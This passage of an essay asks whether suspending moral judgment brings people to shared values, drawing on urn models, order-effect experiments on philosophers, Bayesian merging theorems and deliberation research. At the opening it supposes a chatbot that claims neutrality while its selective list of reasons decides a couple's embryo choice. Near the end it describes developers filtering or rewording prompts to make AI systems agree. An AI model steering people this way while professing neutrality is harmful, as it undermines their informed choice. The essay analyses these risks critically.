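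Suppose the couple ask for such a summary, and the chatbot lists five reasons to donate their embryos to research and two to let them perish. When they ask which it recommends, it replies that only they can decide. They choose donation because that list was longer. The chatbot has suspended judgment, and the couple believe they have made up their own minds, but its choice of which reasons to list determined their decision without anyone weighing those reasons. Reading the list may also make them more confident, as the medical students were when their checklists omitted the right diagnosis.

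Relying on the same chatbot also makes second opinions less useful. In the earlier example, a second adviser was sometimes worth consulting because the two advisers formed their opinions independently. If both had repeated the same model's answer, the second would have added nothing. Developers who use people's moral judgments to train or check a model could face the same problem if those people had consulted an earlier version of it.

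An AI can reduce these risks without taking over the decision. It could ask the couple what they think before showing them any arguments, so they can notice what changes their minds. If it favors one answer, it could tell them so, say how strongly, and give the best case against it. The couple can resist a stated preference more easily than one hidden in the order of a list. They might still follow it, but they would know they were taking advice.

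An institution needs a firmer rule. A hospital committee might approve whatever its software recommends, expecting it to refer difficult cases back. If the software behaves like the models in the kidney experiments, it will hardly ever do so. The committee could instead choose in advance which kinds of case its members will always review, and have them write down their views before they see the recommendation.

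## Whether suspension brings reflectors to the same values

Suppose the members of that hospital committee each write down who should get a kidney before they see the software's recommendation, and they all write the same thing. If they all choose the younger patient because she has more years ahead of her, they agree on values, at least for this case. If they all write that they can't say yet, they agree only to withhold judgment. If they all write "draw lots", they agree on a procedure, though they might have picked different patients if each had chosen alone. Only the first case is value convergence, though all three can look harmonious from outside.

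People who all suspend judgment may disagree once they have to judge. In September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee whom she had accused of assault, both testified before a Senate committee. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) compares polls from before and after the hearing. Beforehand, 42% of the public were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days later, 22% were unsure, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh. By then, 73% of Democrats believed her and 74% of Republicans believed him. The question was one of fact rather than value, and the polls did not follow individuals, but many people seem to have waited for the same testimony and then divided along party lines.

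Agreement on a procedure can last much longer, even among people who want different things. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who needed to prevent overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves and never had to agree on who deserved the most fish.

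### A toy model of early commitment

People often settle on an early answer and stop reconsidering it, so a woman who decides in the first week that her stored embryos have no claim on her might have concluded the opposite if she had heard the arguments in a different order. Putting off the judgment should make the order matter less.

A Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, illustrates the idea, though its numbers don't measure anything about real people. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red balls represent considerations in favour of donating the embryos to research, and blue balls represent considerations against. The rule models a person whose present leaning affects which considerations she notices or accepts next.

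After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. Every possible number of red balls remains equally likely after any number of further draws. The share of red eventually settles at a value anywhere between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.29.

Suppose that before the drawing begins, someone adds 18 balls, each coloured by a fair coin toss. These balls represent the considerations the woman hears while she suspends judgment, so their colours do not depend on her leaning. The urn then usually starts with a fairly even mix, and each new ball changes the mix less. The standard deviation of the final share falls to about 0.15. With 198 such balls, it falls to about 0.05.

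So far the early evidence has been balanced. But two people may have grown up in different places, read different books and trusted different friends. Suppose 30% of one person's early considerations are red and 70% of the other's are. The table shows how far apart two reflectors end up on average.

| Considerations heard before the drawing begins | Both hear 50% red | One hears 30% red, the other 70% |
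|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 198 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

When two people both hear balanced evidence, delaying judgment brings them together. When their evidence differs, delay leaves them slightly further apart on average and makes the direction of their disagreement predictable. With no delay, either person is equally likely to end up with more red. After 18 considerations, the person who heard more red ends up with more red about 96% of the time. Suspending judgment therefore removes accidental differences, but not those that come from different starting points.

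Agreement in the model also doesn't mean that anyone is right. If 90% of the considerations that two children in a slaveholding society hear favour slavery, a long delay before judging will reliably lead both to the same wrong opinion. They would be more likely to reach the right one by seeking out an abolitionist's arguments than by waiting.

The model also makes suspension look better than it is by assuming that a person who withholds judgment hears both sides evenly. Wagner's juror already leans toward guilt after one witness. If a leaning affects what people take in even before they commit, they hear the two sides unevenly while still withholding judgment. A reflector could guard against this by having someone else choose what she reads, or at least the order.

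### Order effects in moral judgment

The order in which people consider moral cases does affect their judgments, and training in philosophy does not seem to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) gave hypothetical moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. This result raised a problem for what Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the "expertise defense", the argument that findings about ordinary people's intuitions may not apply to trained philosophers.

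Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to make the effect go away. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Many of them read two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, somebody can flip a switch to send it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path.

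Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Among those who rated both acts, 24% gave them the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. The order mostly affected ratings of the switch. Across the whole experiment, which also included a version with a trapdoor instead of a push, flipping the switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned one way of killing a person to save five seem to have judged the next one more harshly.

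Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on these cases. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 56% rated the two acts equally when the switch case came second, compared with 26% when it came first. This difference was larger than among other philosophers, though that could be due to chance.

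These results are good evidence that early judgments influence later ones, but they do not show that suspending judgment fails, because everyone had to rate the first case before seeing the second. The extra 15 seconds let people think longer about one case, but suspending judgment would mean rating neither case until they had read both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman hoped that philosophers would anticipate the second case, since most of the philosophers knew the puzzle, but anticipating a case is weaker than withholding an answer until one has seen it. A better test would ask one group to rate each case as they read it and another to rate both cases at the end.

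It is also unclear whether the order of cases changes people's principles or only their ratings of the cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the earlier experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed it when the cases came in one order and 46% when they came in the other. In the later experiment the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference well within the range of chance. If order changes only the ratings, someone who reflects for long enough may be able to correct them.

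### When shared evidence brings opinions together

In the urn, the later evidence depends on the opinion it is supposed to correct, but outside evidence can bring different opinions closer together. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the example of a coin whose bias nobody knows. Suppose one person starts as if she had already seen one head and one tail, so she gives heads a probability of 0.5. Another starts as if he had seen nine heads and one tail, so he gives it 0.9. They then watch 100 tosses, and 60 are heads. She now gives heads a probability of 61/102, or about 0.60, and he gives it 69/110, or about 0.63.

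Her arithmetic is the same as for the urn, with heads in place of red balls. Opinions about the coin converge because its chance of landing heads doesn't depend on what she expects, while the chance of drawing a red ball depends on what is already in the urn. So whether people reflecting on values come to agree depends a lot on whether new considerations come from outside their present outlook, as when they talk to someone with a very different life, or whether they choose the considerations themselves.

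David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about merging opinions in 1962. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) state it in *Merging and testing opinions* for people who observe an endless sequence of zeros and ones and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If each person gives nonzero probability to every event that the other does, a condition called mutual absolute continuity, then each can be sure, with probability 1, that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event will shrink toward zero.

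A single certainty can violate this condition, mild as it sounds. Suppose a husband is certain that the coin is fair, while his wife thinks it may land heads 60% of the time. If it does, she will come to expect 60% heads, but he will go on expecting 50% however long they watch. Pomatto and colleagues show that the condition is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient.

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires people to meet the condition. When there are infinitely many possibilities, as with the exact duration of a boxing match, nobody can give every one of them a positive probability. They also prove a result for people who meet the condition only partly. If the wife meets it to degree 0.9 with respect to her husband, and they share evidence that eventually settles everything, she must give a probability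 of 0.9 to their opinions merging and the remaining 0.1 to their ending up as far apart as possible.

In the short run, shared evidence can divide people even if they are certain of nothing. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with a coin, which we can adapt to the couple. Both have a credence of 0.5 that donating their embryos is right. They plan to see a counsellor, and neither knows what she will recommend. The wife is 90% confident that the recommendation will be right, but the husband is only 10% confident of this, because he believes the counsellor usually gets such questions wrong. Though they agree now, either recommendation will therefore make them disagree sharply. If the counsellor recommends donating, the wife's credence rises to 0.9 and the husband's falls to 0.1. If she recommends against it, the wife's falls to 0.1 and the husband's rises to 0.9.

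*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent conflict between results like these to different definitions of polarization. Earlier examples also suggest that people polarize only when they are unsure about something besides the question itself, as the couple are about the counsellor. The couple would therefore benefit from discussing whom they trust, and why, before the appointment.

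In the example, neither spouse could predict which way their own credence would move. But *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* points out that people who drift apart by sorting into like-minded social circles can often predict how their opinions will develop, which a standard Bayesian never can. This suggests that if someone suspending judgment can already tell which way the next year of reading and conversation will move her, she should either adjust her credence now or look for different company.

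### Why values may not merge

Someone can hold a conviction in Gloor's sense without being certain of it, so convictions alone need not violate the theorem's condition. The more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes people share a stream of observations that eventually settles every question they disagree about. Repeated tosses will reveal a coin's bias, but it is hard to say what observation would settle whether an embryo has a claim to life.

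Suppose the wife's credence that an embryo has a claim is 0.7 and the husband's is 0.2. They learn exactly when an embryo's nerve cells begin to form. If each thinks this fact was equally likely whether or not embryos have a claim, neither changes their credence. They could learn every fact in embryology this way and still be at 0.7 and 0.2, making the same predictions about every embryo but disagreeing about what they owe it. If they think the fact matters, they have already accepted some moral principle connecting nerve cells with claims, and they may disagree about that principle.

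Moral intuitions might serve as evidence instead, but each person has her own, and the experiments on order suggest that the intuitions she reports depend partly on what she has just judged. The spouses can tell each other their intuitions, though they may weigh them differently, as they did with the counsellor's advice.

The theorem is also about beliefs, whereas values may partly be wants. Two people who agree about every fact, including what embryos are, may still care about embryos to different degrees. And if a person's values are under-defined, there may be nothing definite for her opinion about them to merge with.

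### What deliberation does

People seldom reflect alone, and discussion can bring in considerations from outside. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 debates on Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. They used language models to classify the replies and found that conceding a point was the strongest predictor of a changed mind, followed by showing empathy. Replies that challenged the poster's assumptions or changed the subject were less likely to succeed. Appeals to logic and evidence also had a slight negative association with success.

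This is some encouragement for people who hold their opinions loosely, since someone who concedes a point has at least stopped defending it. But repliers may concede more often to posters who are already wavering, and people who use this forum have volunteered to have their minds changed. A badge also records only that the poster's view changed. If two people each adopted the other's view, both would have changed their minds, but they would disagree as much as before.

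Organised discussion of moral questions does not reliably produce agreement either. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* describes dialogues about which costly medicines a public health system should pay for. The organisers sent participants a sheet of moral arguments in advance, then had them place stickers on a scale to show how far they supported each policy. The organisers found it difficult to help participants find common ground. But they also chose not to press for consensus when people held opposing views, so participants might have agreed with more time.

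When groups agree, the reason may be conformity. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* describes earlier research in which people moved their moral views toward what they thought most people believed. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, a study of what to do with soil removed after the Fukushima nuclear accident, distinguishes changes that come from thoughtful deliberation from those that follow the majority or the loudest voices. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what people think privately. *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing* recommends recording opinions before and after a discussion, and notes that confidential questionnaires can reduce the pressure people feel from comparing themselves with others.

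The same protocol warns of the group polarization that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described, in which like-minded people become more extreme after talking together. Opponents of gun control, for example, may oppose it more strongly after discussing it with one another. Such polarization can look like convergence to anyone who studies only one group. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* had participants privately rate solutions to moral dilemmas from 1 to 8, before and after discussion, and counted a move toward the nearer end of the scale as a move toward extremism. Suppose the four members of one group begin at 2, 3, 3 and 4 and all finish at 1, while those of another begin at 5, 6, 6 and 7 and all finish at 8. The members of each group agree with one another, but the gap between the groups' averages has grown from 3 points to 7.

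Suspending judgment could weaken this effect if group members held back their opinions until they had heard from outsiders. If they suspended judgment but talked only to each other, they would hear mostly arguments for the side they already favoured, much like a reflector in the urn model whose early evidence is 70% red.

### Whether to expect convergence

Some writers hope that better knowledge and much longer reflection will lead people to agree about values, even though a few hours of discussion do not. Assadi sets out three ways this could happen, without committing to any of them. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more doubtful in *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future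 good and be motivated to bring it about.

Many moral disagreements may be about facts. In Assadi's example, a socialist and a conservative want to distribute different political literature, but they might come to agree if social scientists could reliably tell them which policies work. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that advanced AI could clear up many factual and logical mistakes. But they think present agreement about goods such as health and wealth is misleading, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences can both want a cure for malaria. With technology powerful enough to shape lives for a specific purpose, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second might consider almost worthless.

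If moral realism is true, future people might agree about ethics for the same reason they agree about physics. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely in that case, but they expect the truth to strike most people as strange. People might learn it and not act on it, just as many now conclude that they should give more to charity but don't. If believing it would compel them to act, they might avoid finding out.

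Assadi's last possibility is that there are no independent moral truths, but people would still reach similar values if they all idealized their values in the same way. He concedes that there may be no single correct way to idealize them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even a shared theory would leave much unsettled. Two people who both want to maximise happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet. They would also have to make judgment calls about how to reflect, a point Gloor makes too.

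Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have set out from the same spot and gone 10 metres. They must still be close together, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If each keeps walking in her own direction, the distance between them grows in proportion to how far they walk. Even if they wander at random, walking 100 times as far puts them about 10 times as far apart on average. In the urn, by contrast, each new ball changes the share of red less than the last, so the share settles down. Reflection is like the walk if a new argument can move someone as far in her thousandth year of thought as in her first, and like the urn if new arguments move her less as her earlier conclusions accumulate.

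Many societies have come to reject slavery and accept democracy, which offers some hope of agreement. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that we would tend to approve of modern values whatever they were, because we grew up with them. They also suggest other explanations for the trend, including which countries happened to industrialise first and pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president reported a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, so the pressure seems to have eventually changed their beliefs as well as their behaviour.

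Their pessimism depends heavily on a premise they defend elsewhere, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that premise, two groups that agree about nearly everything could each regard the other's ideal future as a great loss. If the range is wider, rough agreement would be enough, as it often is in ordinary choices. A wife with a credence of 0.6 that donating is right and a husband with a credence of 0.9 may both sign the same donation form. People may also agree on what to rule out, such as torturing animals for fun, long before they agree on what would be best. The case against expecting full convergence is strong, but it is much weaker evidence that reflection cannot narrow disagreement about the worst options.

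### Whether a good outcome needs it

People who disagree may still reach an outcome they all like. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Similarly, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether such trades could lead to a nearly ideal future even if as few as one person in a million had the right values and the motivation to promote them. Like earlier proposals for dividing up the galaxies, this would require people to keep their agreements and not make threats.

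Assadi gives a reason to value convergence even where trade is possible. People who share a goal completely gain nothing by leaving the work to others, but competition between people whose goals differ can produce an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen. For example, early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between independent groups, or weapons that favoured defence could each prevent such an outcome without shared values, though he warns that a world government might become a tyranny.

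In a 2026 interview for Forethought, Moorhouse and Wei Dai discussed whether a good future requires philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. In EA Forum comments, Dai doubts that most people have either the mental capacity or a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. If that is right, an institution that combined everyone's opinions fairly would still be combining poor ones. Agreement among the same people would be no safer, and might be worse, because nobody would be left to object.

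Suspending judgment may help people compromise more than it helps them reach the same values. Two people who have not made up their minds can choose a fair rule for settling the matter before either knows whom it will favour, as the university committee did when it fixed its standard for the cell test in advance. A couple could likewise agree now on what they will do if they are still divided on their son's third birthday. This would be harder to negotiate once each had a side to defend.

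### Agreement that depends on when people stop

Agreement can also be an artefact of when people stop reflecting. Suppose the couple have no stable opinion about their embryos. Each month, each is equally likely to favour donation or disposal, whatever they thought the month before. They decide to stop as soon as they agree. They have a 50% chance of agreeing in the first month and a 94% chance of agreeing by the fourth. They may then feel that reflection has brought them together, but if they had continued for another month, they would have been as likely to disagree as to agree. Anyone who ends a long reflection as soon as people agree risks the same mistake.

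Counting only the people who have finished deliberating can mislead researchers in a similar way. Suppose that half of all couples would eventually favour donation and half disposal, but that the first group takes one year to decide and the second takes five. After two years, every couple that has decided favours donation. A survey that left out the undecided would show complete agreement, even though the couples would eventually divide evenly. If opinion in the clinic also made the undecided couples doubt themselves, some of them might join the apparent consensus.

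Developers can produce agreement among AI systems by choosing which results to keep. Speakers in another Forethought interview discussed how selecting against "weird" results of moral reasoning could lock in something mediocre. If developers ask ten systems to reflect on ethics and discard the four whose conclusions seem strange, the other six may agree only because of that filtering. One of the discarded conclusions might have been right despite seeming strange, like an early argument against slavery. Since rewording a question can change a model's moral verdict, developers could also get agreement by trying different wordings until the systems gave the same answer.

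Even a settled opinion is weak evidence of convergence. The share of red balls in a Pólya urn always settles, but two urns that start out identical can settle at 0.2 and 0.8. A person whose opinion has stopped changing cannot tell from this whether she would have reached the same opinion if she had heard the arguments in a different order. She could learn more by comparing her thinking with that of people who started with different views, including those who are still undecided.

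The couple can protect themselves more simply by choosing a date in advance, writing down their answers separately on that day, and doing the same a month later. If their opinions really were as changeable as coin tosses, they would have only a one-in-four chance of agreeing both times.
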